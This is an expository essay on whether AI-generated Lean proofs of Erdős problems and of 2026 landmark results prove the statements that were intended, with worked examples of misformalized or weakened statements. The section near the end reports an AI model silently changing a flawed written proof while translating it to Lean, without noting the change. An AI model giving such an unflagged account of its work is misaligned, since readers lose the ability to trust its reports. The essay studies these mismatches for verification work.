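Lean users began to check the claim the same morning. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread in the Lean community's archive, Anh Nguyễn reported the proof at 08:53 on 30 November and asked whether it was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied 41 minutes later that somebody who knew the Erdős problems had to confirm the statement first, because the formal version seemed to have an issue. He also noted that the proof was very short. Bloom replied at 12:01 that the proof was correct and settled a question Erdős had asked in at least one source. He added that this was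 the easier of two versions, and that the proof did not appear to have any bearing on the harder one.

Buzzard's suspicion about the Lean code was also right, but for a different reason. According to Firsching and colleagues, an unintended extra hypothesis weakened the formal statement. Aristotle's proof didn't use this hypothesis, so the proof also worked for the corrected statement.

### The easy proof

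Bloom considers Aristotle's proof to be at the level of a mathematics competition. The proof has two steps and relies on Brown's criterion, a known result.

The first step begins with a list of all the powers in increasing order. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49. Suppose the sums of the entries so far cover every integer from 0 to T, the total of those entries. Adding the next entry, x, to each of these sums covers every integer from x to T + x. If x ≤ T + 1, there is no gap between the two ranges, so the sums now cover every integer from 0 to T + x. If every entry satisfies this condition, the sums cover all natural numbers.

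The second step is to show that x never exceeds T + 1. For each base d, let dᵉ be its smallest power not yet used. The powers of d already used add up to

1 + d + … + dᵉ⁻¹ = (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1).

Since x is the smallest unused power of any base, dᵉ is at least x, and this sum is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding up over all the bases gives

T ≥ (x − 1) · [1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)] ≥ x − 1,

because the problem assumes that the bracket is at least 1. That completes the proof, and it gives slightly more than Erdős asked for, since it covers every natural number and not only the large ones.

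Both steps fail in the 1996 version. With k = 1, the list for the bases 3, 4 and 7 begins 3, 4, 7, 9. No sum of its entries equals 1, so the sums never cover a full range starting at 0. The second step fails because the powers of d already used now add up to (dᵉ − d)/(d − 1), so the same calculation guarantees only T ≥ x − 4, which can leave a gap before x. A proof would have to show that a long run of consecutive sums exists further up and keeps growing.

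Bloom suggested, as pure speculation, that Erdős may have had the hard version in mind in 1997 and miswritten it. The 1996 paper oddly doesn't mention the easy argument, so its four authors may have overlooked it. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version.

The repository now states the two versions separately. In Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the solved theorem uses `sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0`, where the 0 allows powers from d⁰ = 1 upward. The 1996 conjecture uses `sumsOfDistinctPowers d k` with k ≠ 0 and includes the condition on common factors. In May 2026 the file credited Alexeev and Aristotle with the solved theorem and nobody with the conjecture. A reader who knows Lean but not the 1996 paper would have no reason to object to the 0.

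### Problems 56, 480 and 728

Alexeev described his work with Aristotle in a December 2025 guest post on the Xena blog. Two smaller cases from that work, Problems 56 and 480, already had answers. The faulty statements happened to lead to the same ones.

**Problem 56 (missing hypothesis).** This problem concerns sets of numbers from 1 to N in which no k + 1 members are pairwise coprime. Numbers are pairwise coprime if no two of them share a factor greater than 1. The multiples of the first k primes form such a set, because any k + 1 of them must include two multiples of the same prime. Erdős asked whether this set is always the largest possible. He meant the question for N at least as large as the k-th prime, but even with that hypothesis the answer is no. Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian found a counterexample in 1994, with k = 212.

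Without the condition on N, there is a short counterexample with k = 3 and N = 4. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} doesn't contain four pairwise coprime numbers, because 2 and 4 share a factor. It has four elements, but only three numbers up to 4 are multiples of 2, 3 or 5. A prover that finds this refutes the formal statement and gives the correct answer to Erdős's question, but its counterexample is nothing like the one from 1994.

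**Problem 480: a condition on the wrong variable.** Take any infinite sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … of numbers between 0 and 1. The question is whether there are infinitely many pairs m and n with

|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n).

In words, some terms of the sequence must be close in value, and the further apart their positions, the closer their values must be. Fan Chung and Ronald Graham proved in the 1980s that such pairs always exist. The formal statement needed to exclude n = 0, where n is the gap between the two positions, but it put the condition on m instead. When n = 0, the left side is |xₘ − xₘ| = 0 and the right side is 1/0, which Lean also defines as 0. The inequality 0 ≤ 0 holds for every m, so there are infinitely many pairs and the theorem is vacuous.

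This slip is easy to miss because the statement did have a condition of the right form, "not equal to 0", and someone skimming the code for an exclusion of zero would have found one.

**Problem 728**, which is vaguely worded, comes from a paper by Erdős, Graham, Ruzsa and Straus. The problem is to find infinitely many a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! while a + b exceeds n by more than C log n. Both a and b must be at least some fixed fraction of n.

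The wording allows a trivial solution. If b = n, the condition says that a!·n! divides n!·a!, which is always true, and a + b exceeds n by a, which can be arbitrarily large. A sensible reading therefore also requires a and b to be well below n. The wording also leaves unclear whether a small C is enough or the result should hold however large C is.

In January 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts, got a solution from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and Barreto used Aristotle to turn it into a Lean proof. The argument avoids the trivial case by choosing n = 2m, a = m and b = m + k, so that a and b are both close to n/2 and a + b exceeds n by k. After cancelling factorials, the condition is that the binomial coefficient "m + k choose k" divides "2m choose m".

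The first version of the argument showed that the whole product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divides "2m choose m", which is more than necessary, because only that product divided by k!, or "m + k choose k", has to divide it. This works only when k is a small multiple of log n, and Sothanaphan (2026) notes in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that similar results had already been published. Barreto then asked the model about arbitrarily large C, and it repaired the proof by restoring the division by k!.

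The Lean proof is sound for either reading of C. To decide which reading Erdős would have cared about, people reread his paper and asked which version would have been worth posing.

### Sixty-three correct answers, thirteen to the intended question

Loose wording can cause the same trouble even when a proof doesn't use Lean. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026) ran Aletheia, an AI research agent that uses Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary prose, and its built-in checker, which reads them in that form, passed 212 as possibly correct.

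Mathematicians then graded the 212 answers. They could not clearly grade 12, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 came out as follows:

| Grade | Answers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct as worded, but not what Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and what Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

Sixty-three answers were correct for the problems as worded, but 50 of them (79%) did not address the intended question. Feng and colleagues call these 50 vacuous, though they add that not all of the misread problems had trivial solutions. The other 13 answers addressed the intended question, but 9 of those problems already had solutions in the literature.

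Some of the 50 came from an omission or copying error, on the website or in Erdős's own papers. More often the problem used a term with several accepted meanings, and Aletheia had to guess which one applied because it had not received the definitions on Bloom's website. One such term was "convolution", a way of combining two functions f and g into a third. The value of the additive convolution at n is the sum of f(a)g(b) over all a and b with a + b = n, while the Dirichlet convolution uses all a and b with ab = n. If f and g always equal 1, the additive convolution counts the ways to write n as a sum of two numbers, and the Dirichlet convolution counts the divisors of n. Another was "complete", which describes a sequence whose sums cover all large integers. In the strong sense, the sums must still do so after any finitely many terms are deleted. The two versions of Problem 124 differ in much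 the same way, since the harder one deletes the first few powers of each base.

The 79% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many Erdős problems are badly posed. Aletheia would presumably have misread fewer problems if its instructions had included the website's definitions. The selection also favored misreadings, because the graders saw only answers that had passed the checker, and a problem misread as an easier one is more likely to be answered correctly. The 50 cases are 7% of all 700 problems, but nobody knows how many of the others also have an easy misreading that Aletheia failed to find or exploit.

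The study shows that when a prover can choose among readings of a problem, a correct proof is weak evidence that it answered the intended question. A formal proof would not have helped, since Aletheia could just as easily have formalized the wrong reading of "convolution".

Problem 75 is the most troubling case because its solution was not trivial. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as stated on the website, which had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős. Feng and colleagues learned only after consulting outside experts that the paper's formulation was flawed and that Erdős had meant something else. Buzzard's warning sign for Problem 124, a suspiciously short proof, would not have revealed the flaw.

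### Choosing the reading in advance

The research group Epoch AI tried to settle such questions before any AI system saw the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a benchmark of 68 conjectures stated in Lean. Bloom selected problems that were open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and interesting. An AI system passes by proving a conjecture or its negation.

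When a problem contained several candidate questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. Fifty of the 68 statements came from Formal Conjectures, and Bloom chose which version to use when it had several. An AI system formalized the other 18, and Bloom compared each with the original problem.

One problem, Hadwiger–Nelson, needed a different form. The task is to find the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. In Formal Conjectures the solver has to supply the number, but the benchmark instead has three conjectures, one for each value, so that each can be proved or disproved. This also rules out an empty answer such as "the smallest number of colors that works", the kind of loophole that remained in the repaired miniF2F.

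The benchmark checks submissions with comparator, so a prover can't swap in an easier question, but the trusted statements may be wrong. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that the team's 18 new statements are fairly simple and had passed a first review. It adds that the team members are not Lean experts, that errors may exist, and that they were looking for more reviewers.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The list of solutions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions no faulty statement, but this is weak evidence that there were none, since the page records solutions and doesn't audit the statements.

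The failed attempts are better evidence about whether the statements contain easy loopholes. Adamczewski and Bloom report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 5 of the 68 conjectures in at least one run. It also made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the others, two to five for each, and resolved none. An error like the one in Problem 480 would have allowed a proof in a few lines, and one like that in Problem 56 would have allowed an equally quick refutation. These 56 statements are therefore unlikely to contain an easy loophole, but they could still differ from what Erdős meant in a way that leaves them just as hard.

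Such a difference can be small, as in the Erdős–Sós conjecture (Problem 548), one of the five solved problems. It concerns graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by edges, and trees, which are connected graphs without cycles. In its usual form, the conjecture is that a graph on n vertices with more than (k − 1)n/2 edges contains every tree on k + 1 vertices. The benchmark's short description instead requires at least (k − 1)n/2 + 1 edges. The two versions are equivalent when (k − 1)n is even, but when it is odd, the benchmark's version requires one more edge and is slightly weaker. For k = 2 and n = 3, for example, the usual form covers graphs with two or three edges, while the description covers only the triangle, which has three.

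The difference is harmless here because the argument behind GPT-6 Astra's proof, as Adamczewski and Bloom summarize it, gives the usual form. But readers can only know that by looking at the proof as well as the statement.

### Why these cases give no error rate

Each of these mismatches was found because somebody who knew the subject looked. Bloom recognized the easy version of Problem 124 within hours, but he runs the website and had read the 1996 paper. Experts on the subject of Problem 75 had to tell Feng and colleagues that its wording was wrong. A less famous collection of conjectures may have no such reader. Publicity also affects which mismatches are found, since people examine an announced breakthrough more closely than a routine database entry. To find out how many of the website's 318 Lean solutions answer what Erdős meant, somebody would have to check each one against the intended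 problem, as Bloom did for Problem 124.

The nearest thing to a complete count covers one small batch. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, a figure that Quanta Magazine repeats. The agent worked from the statements in Formal Conjectures, where one problem can have several parts and variants. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements belong to seven problems:

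| Problems | What the agent settled |
|---|---|
| 26, 125, 152, 846 | The problem, unambiguously |
| 741 | Two of three readings of its first part |
| 12 | Two of its three parts |
| 138 | Only a variant, though one that Erdős also posed |

Problem 741 is whether a set of natural numbers whose pairwise sums have positive density can always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. A set's density is the share of the natural numbers it occupies in the long run. If this share keeps fluctuating, the set has no exact density, only an upper and a lower density, which are the highest and lowest levels to which the share keeps returning. The answer to the problem depends on which density is meant. The agent correctly disproved the claim for exact density and correctly proved it for upper density, while the lower-density version remains open.

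Seven problems are too few to estimate a general rate, and none of these statements was necessarily misformalized. But in three of the seven cases, the claim "the AI solved this Erdős problem" needs a qualification that the kernel's check doesn't show.

### A trivial proof as an error report

Some maintainers of these collections welcome such proofs. A three-line proof of a supposedly hard conjecture shows exactly where the statement is defective, without taking up an expert's time. Firsching and colleagues regularly run provers on the statements in Formal Conjectures, and most of what people find when they inspect the resulting proofs and refutations is misformalized statements. In Nguyễn's thread, Joseph Myers similarly suggested running an AI system on the entire repository and publishing the misformalized statements it exposes along with its successes and failures.

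Sometimes the mathematics improves as well as the code. Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. Attempts to formalize it showed that the question needed more conditions. If k = 3, no prime can divide the value, so only 1 and −1 qualify. If some prime power pᵏ⁻² divides f(n) for every n, the answer is trivially no. The problem now excludes both cases, along with every k that is a power of two. For Problem 124, the false alarm produced a short new theorem and a clear statement of what is still open.

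This is a good reason to run provers on conjectures early, but only if somebody treats an easy proof as a possible error. Tenev announced the proof of Problem 124 as a solution, and any benchmark that only counts accepted proofs would count it as one too. The method also finds only faults that a prover can exploit. A conjecture that is slightly misstated but still hard produces no proof, and so no report. If a prover eventually settles such a conjecture, as Aletheia did with Problem 75, the proof may be long and interesting enough that nobody questions the statement.

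## Large results of 2026 and the statements they proved

Few people have read any one Erdős problem closely. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics and physics, and many more experts read the statements of those conjectures. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had to read a single short definition in Mathlib, while the classification of finite simple groups required thousands of lines of new definitions. For the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills problems, experts also had to decide what would count as an answer.

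### Navier–Stokes with an external force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and the pressure π of a fluid change over time. For an incompressible fluid in three dimensions they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − ν∆u + ∇π = f and div u = 0,

where ν is the viscosity and f is an external force, such as gravity. The Clay Mathematics Institute made these equations the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth, or whether the velocity can become infinite in finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up.

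Charles Fefferman's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem from 2000 lists four claims, A to D, and a proof of any one of them solves the problem. Claim A is that a smooth solution always exists in infinite space when the force is zero, and claim B is the same for periodically repeating space. Claims C and D are that solutions can break down in these same two settings when a nonzero force is allowed. In full, claim C is that for some smooth starting velocity and smooth force, both fading rapidly at large distances, no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time.

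Options A and C could both be true, because a fluid might stay smooth forever when left alone but blow up under a suitable force. Proving breakdown either with or without a force would win the prize. A proof without a force would also refute A, while a proof with one would leave A open.

OpenAI proved option C in September 2026. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) restates OpenAI's main theorem. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force that vanishes outside a bounded region of space and time, and a smooth flow that starts from rest under this force. The flow has bounded energy and stays within a fixed region, but its maximum speed grows without bound as time approaches 1.

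The theorem meets option C's conditions on the starting velocity and the force, because a fluid at rest has a smooth starting velocity and a force that vanishes outside a bounded region fades fast enough. But option C also requires that no smooth solution lasts for all time. The theorem gives only one solution that breaks down, so another solution with the same force could still last for all time. OpenAI's proof rules this out with a uniqueness lemma, which states that two solutions of the same problem must have the same velocity.

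Option C allows a force f but requires it to stay smooth. One could insert any velocity that blows up into the left side of the equation and call the result f, and OpenAI's force does arise this way. But for a carelessly chosen velocity, f also becomes infinite at time 1. The difficulty is to find a flow whose infinities cancel. Lei and Ren (2026) explain in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* how the construction does this. It starts from a flow that keeps nearly the same shape as it shrinks and speeds up, but leaves a singular stress behind. Small, rapid oscillations cancel the stress through the momentum they carry on average, and further corrections make the remaining force smooth.

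Option C is therefore neither vacuous nor easy, but most specialists were not working on it. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts think of the problem without a force, because they want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its internal dynamics. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the Clay problem settled but says "the most important problem is unsolved". Diego Córdoba, whose work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa on contrived forces prepared the way for the proof, replies that "all fluids we know of are under some kind of external force".

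Constantin and colleagues posted their paper on 18 September, about ten days after OpenAI's announcement. It shows that two features of the construction are incompatible with a zero force. One is the rate at which the flow, averaged over rotations about an axis, speeds up and steepens near the singular point. The other is that the flow is exactly axisymmetric (unchanged by rotation about the axis) in a shrinking core around this point.

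The argument relies on real-analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. If such a function is zero throughout a small ball, it is zero everywhere in the surrounding region. Zero force and uniform gravity are both real-analytic.

1. If the force is real-analytic in space, a classical theorem implies that the velocity is too, at every moment before the supposed blow-up.
2. Subtract a rotated copy of the flow from the flow itself. The difference is zero in the core, so it is zero throughout the region, and the whole flow is axisymmetric.
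3. An axisymmetric flow that speeds up at the given rates, under a force that stays bounded along with its first two derivatives, has bounded velocity at the supposed singular point. So it doesn't blow up there.

This conclusion does not apply to OpenAI's force, which is smooth but not real-analytic. The force is built from cutoff functions, which are zero outside some region but not everywhere.

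The theorem excludes only constructions with both features, so it is narrower than Howlett's conclusion that OpenAI's method can never be extended to the unforced problem. Someone might still remove the force by finding a way to do without the exactly axisymmetric core, though that would probably require a substantially new idea.

The experts Howlett quotes read Fefferman's text to judge whether the theorem matches the question, and none disputes that option C allows a force. The Clay Mathematics Institute was more cautious in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), calling the problem "apparently" settled and its own evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". Hales, in a list of formalized theorems, calls this one "Navier-Stokes forced blowup", which keeps the important qualification that the equations include a force.

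A formal version of option C can be faithful to the official wording and still miss what most specialists wanted to know. Comparing the Lean code with Fefferman's text would not reveal this, because the two would agree. The same was true of Erdős Problem 728, although its wording was vague. Fefferman's wording is precise enough that anyone could have seen in 2000 that a forced blow-up would count.

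### Lean files that leave out the main theorem

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, of which 290 include Lean code by Xena's count. In about 38 of those 290 (13%), the Lean code leaves out the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete.

His example, Lech's multiplicity conjecture, shows how large the gap can be. A local ring describes a shape algebraically near one of its points. Its multiplicity measures how singular that point is, and equals 1 at a smooth point of a curve and 2 at the sharp tip of the curve y² = x³. Roughly, a flat map from a local ring R to a local ring S means that S describes a family of shapes that varies without jumps over the shape R describes. In 1960 Christer Lech conjectured that when such a map exists, the multiplicity of R is at most that of S, meaning that a family can't be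 less singular than the base it varies over.

Paper 194 in the release announces a proof of Lech's conjecture for rings of every dimension and characteristic. The Lean file states Corollary 5.4 of that paper, which Buzzard considers an impressive achievement in itself. The file is in the repository's folder of challenges for comparator, a tool that checks a proof against a separately written statement. Comparator does not check that statement against the paper, so a reader who knows only that the paper is about Lech's conjecture and that its Lean proof passes could easily conclude, mistakenly, that Lean has verified the conjecture.

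This kind of mismatch is easy to find by comparing the main theorem in the paper with the one in the file. The roughly 250 results whose Lean code does state a main theorem are harder to judge, because the formal version may still differ from the written one. Buzzard writes that nobody has yet carried out the necessary tests for many of these papers, though he has no reason to think any would fail.

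The Lean code for the 38 papers adds no formal support for their main theorems. A sign error has already forced the retraction of three papers in the release, none of which had Lean code.

### Statements that rest on new definitions

Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean is itself a large project. The conjecture concerns shapes given by polynomial equations over the complex numbers, and their cohomology, an algebraic record of their holes. Some shapes contained in a larger one determine an element of its cohomology, called a class. The conjecture is that all classes of a certain type are combinations, with rational coefficients, of the classes of shapes given by polynomial equations. Stating this in Lean requires the cycle class map, which assigns each such shape its class, and Mathlib doesn't have it yet. This is partly why the statement proposed for Formal Conjectures in November 2026 depends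 on over 10,000 lines of additional code.

Someone might soon notice a gross mistake in those lines. If the cycle class map sent every shape to zero, the formal statement would be false, and a prover could refute it with a simple example. If the cohomology were zero for every shape, the statement would be trivially true. But a subtler mistake could produce a different problem that is just as hard as the Hodge conjecture. Nobody has proved or refuted the formal statement, so there is no proof that might expose such a mistake.

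In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formally verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that already had a proof. A finite simple group is one that cannot be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number cannot be factored into smaller numbers. Under the classification, every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom's formal statement is in a file in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of Lean code. The file imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 other files. Buzzard estimates that around 5,600 of these lines affect the statement's meaning. They contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully.

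Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is a good argument, but the proof is strong evidence only that the list of finite simple groups leaves nothing out. Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, mistakenly described some other group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list, so the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and the kernel could not have accepted a proof of it.

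The proof is much weaker evidence that the list contains nothing extra. If the definition of an infinite family admits groups that don't belong, the theorem becomes weaker and easier to prove. A definition loose enough to include every finite simple group would make it trivial. Axiom's code is far too large for a definition that loose to be likely, but a smaller excess could remain unless the formal theorem also states that everything on the list is a simple group of the right kind.

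One could test the sporadic definitions more directly by proving in Lean that each one gives a simple group of the known size, which for the Monster is about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Each sporadic group is the only finite simple group of its size, so such a proof would confirm the definition without anyone having to follow the construction.

A counterexample has the opposite weakness, since it may fail to meet a condition that the formal statement left out. Alain Connes conjectured that, for a certain class of infinite groups, the group can be recovered from its von Neumann algebra, an algebra of operators built from it. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* explains that OpenAI disproved this with an infinite list of groups, no two of them isomorphic, that all have the same algebra. To count as counterexamples, the groups must also have Kazhdan's property (T), a strong restriction on how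 a group can act on spaces of vectors.

Here a definition that is too loose makes the conjecture easier to disprove. If the formal version of property (T) were too weak, a prover could use groups that Connes had excluded, and if the formal statement counted too many algebras as the same, the algebras would be easier to match. If property (T) were too strict, the result would still disprove the conjecture, since the groups would meet a stronger condition than Connes required. When checking such a statement, it therefore makes sense to start with the definitions that would make the prover's task easier if they were wrong.

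### The Riemann hypothesis, a statement already in Mathlib

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean library of 17 million lines. Almost none of those lines affect what the theorem means. Mathlib already defined `RiemannHypothesis` in a few lines. It means that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s other than 1, −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

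The excluded negative numbers are the "trivial zeros", and the statement would be false without this exclusion. The only other symbol that needs checking is ζ, the Riemann zeta function. Mathlib includes proofs that its version equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. Only one function has both properties away from that point, so a reader who trusts those two theorems doesn't need to study how Mathlib constructs ζ. Buzzard had no such theorems for the sporadic groups in Tau Ceti.

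A joint statement appeared the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), endorsed by the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and by the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library. It certifies both the statement and the proof as correct, using the four criteria that Buzzard had set out on the Xena blog nine days earlier:

- **The statement is right.** Experts in Lean and in number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's definition.
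- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof.

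Only the first of these needed human judgment about mathematics, and people had made that judgment before the proof existed. The vetting was also independent of Alpöge, since he used a statement that others had written. For Lech's conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, each statement came with its proof.

The definition in Mathlib helps only if the proof really uses Mathlib. A 17-million-line library could in principle come with an altered copy in which ζ means something else. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks he ran with the help of Claude Code, including one for this. These are some of his results from the day of the announcement, with the problem that each check guards against:

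| Check | Result | Problem it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | Missing or broken parts |
| List the axioms behind the five headline theorems | Only Lean's standard three | Hidden assumptions, including `sorry` |
| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical byte for byte | Altered definitions |
| Compare the five theorems with separately written statements | All five match | A substituted statement |
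| Run independently written kernels on the exported proof | Accepted | A fault in Lean's own kernel |

When Sutherland last updated the page that day, comparator was still running, and the match in the fourth row came from a different tool. According to the joint statement, comparator also confirmed the match to the Riemann hypothesis.

Compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem requires computing power that most mathematicians don't have, though reading the theorem's statement does not. When the company asked Buzzard to look at the proof, his machine ran out of memory. He said he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

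The confirmation of the Riemann proof does not settle whether the prize will be awarded. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute calls Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and expects an arduous path from there to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It notes that the prize rules predate much of the progress in formal verification, but says the principles behind them remain valid and concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

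The institute requires that people understand why the theorem is true. A faithful statement and a valid proof don't provide this understanding, particularly when the proof is too long for anyone to read. The institute does not suggest that the proof may be wrong or that the statement may be misformalized.

### Yang–Mills and the meaning of "existence"

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The Clay problem about it has two parts: proving that the theory exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions, and proving that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's October 2026 proof is about existence.

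No single definition in Mathlib could have settled what counts as Yang–Mills theory. Mathematicians have lists of axioms that any quantum field theory should satisfy, but theories in which particles never interact also satisfy them, so a proof that an object satisfies the axioms would not show that it is Yang–Mills theory. The formal theorem must also connect the object to the physics, and specialists have to judge which connections are enough.

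A committee of five took on this task: Michael Douglas, David Gross (chair), Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had written the official description of the Clay problem with Edward Witten. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement of 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe their work as checking that the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code match the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal and informal versions agree.

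In a later statement, of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues report that this check found OpenAI's chosen formal theorem "initially a bit too weak" to show that the object it describes really is Yang–Mills theory. They formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The construction therefore seems to have been sound, but the theorem stated too little about it.

Among these large results, this is the clearest case of experts catching a weakened statement. Lean would have accepted a valid proof of the weaker theorem, and someone who knew Lean but not quantum field theory would probably not have noticed anything missing. The committee writes that the hard question for such a problem is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

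The committee had withheld OpenAI's material during its review, which caused much controversy. It defends a short, fixed delay, arguing that the material can then appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. However, it concedes that the group that applies such a policy should not also set it, so on 25 November it released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed and listing any problems it already knew of. Early release lets more people look for mismatches, but it leaves the first readers without an expert account of what the formal theorem covers.

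The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the Riemann proof within a day because specialists had already agreed on the statement. For Yang–Mills, five specialists were still comparing definitions on 3 November and found that they had to add their own requirements.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A paper and its Lean code can state the same theorem but give different proofs. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave an AI model a faulty proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. Asked to turn this argument into a Lean proof, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change. The resulting code compiles and proves the theorem, but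 the written proof is still wrong.

This happens because, in such translations, the AI system usually starts with a formal statement and a written proof and revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in this process tests whether the code follows the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such departures in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The simpler one concerns Lemma 8.6, which is about the equation Nφ = F on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined). N is the derivative in the direction (√2 − 1, 1), F is a given smooth function with average 0, and φ is the smooth solution with average 0. The lemma bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m in terms of F and its derivatives. The paper's bound uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorem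 uses derivatives up to order m + 5.

A short calculation shows where the difference comes from. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of integers k = (k₁, k₂), whose length is written |k|. Solving the equation means dividing each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. Because √2 is irrational, this number is 0 only when k₁ and k₂ are both 0, and F has no wave for that pair because its average is 0. But the number can be as small as about 1/|k|, so the division can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives enlarges it by another factor of about |k|ᵐ.

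If F has bounded derivatives up to order p, its wave for k has size at most about 1/|k|ᵖ. The derivatives of φ up to order m are therefore at most a constant times the sum of 1/|k|^(p − m − 1) over all nonzero k. In two dimensions this sum is finite only if the exponent is greater than 2, so the argument narrowly fails for p = m + 3, where the exponent is exactly 2. The paper uses p = m + 4, which gives an exponent of 3, so the argument works. The Lean proof uses a more general estimate with an exponent of 4, so it requires p = m + 5.

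The Lean bound is weaker because it requires more information about F. The calculation suggests that the paper's bound is also correct, so the example shows a mismatch between the two bounds rather than an error. Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct.

The other mismatch is in the uniqueness lemma, which the proof needs to rule out a second solution that never breaks down. Part of the argument bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball of radius R. The paper's bound depends on a single measure of how far apart two supposed solutions are. The Lean bound also involves the difference between their gradients, and neither bound follows simply from the other. The paper cites a known theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a version of the theorem that is easier to prove from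 scratch. A human formalizer might well have made the same choice.

Neither mismatch affects the main theorem, because the kernel checks only the Lean file, where the later steps use the weaker bound from the Lean version of Lemma 8.6. Needing one more derivative is no obstacle, since F is smooth and has derivatives of every order. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. They dispute only that it verifies the written proof, and they also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is in general harder than any computable problem.

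OpenAI describes its repository as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers. This is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but a reader could take it to include Lemma 8.6. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound elsewhere would have to check the written proof of that lemma, because the Lean code doesn't prove it. The Clay Mathematics Institute hopes people will understand the blow-up, and anyone who wants to will probably also start with the written argument, which referees need to check as carefully as any other proof.

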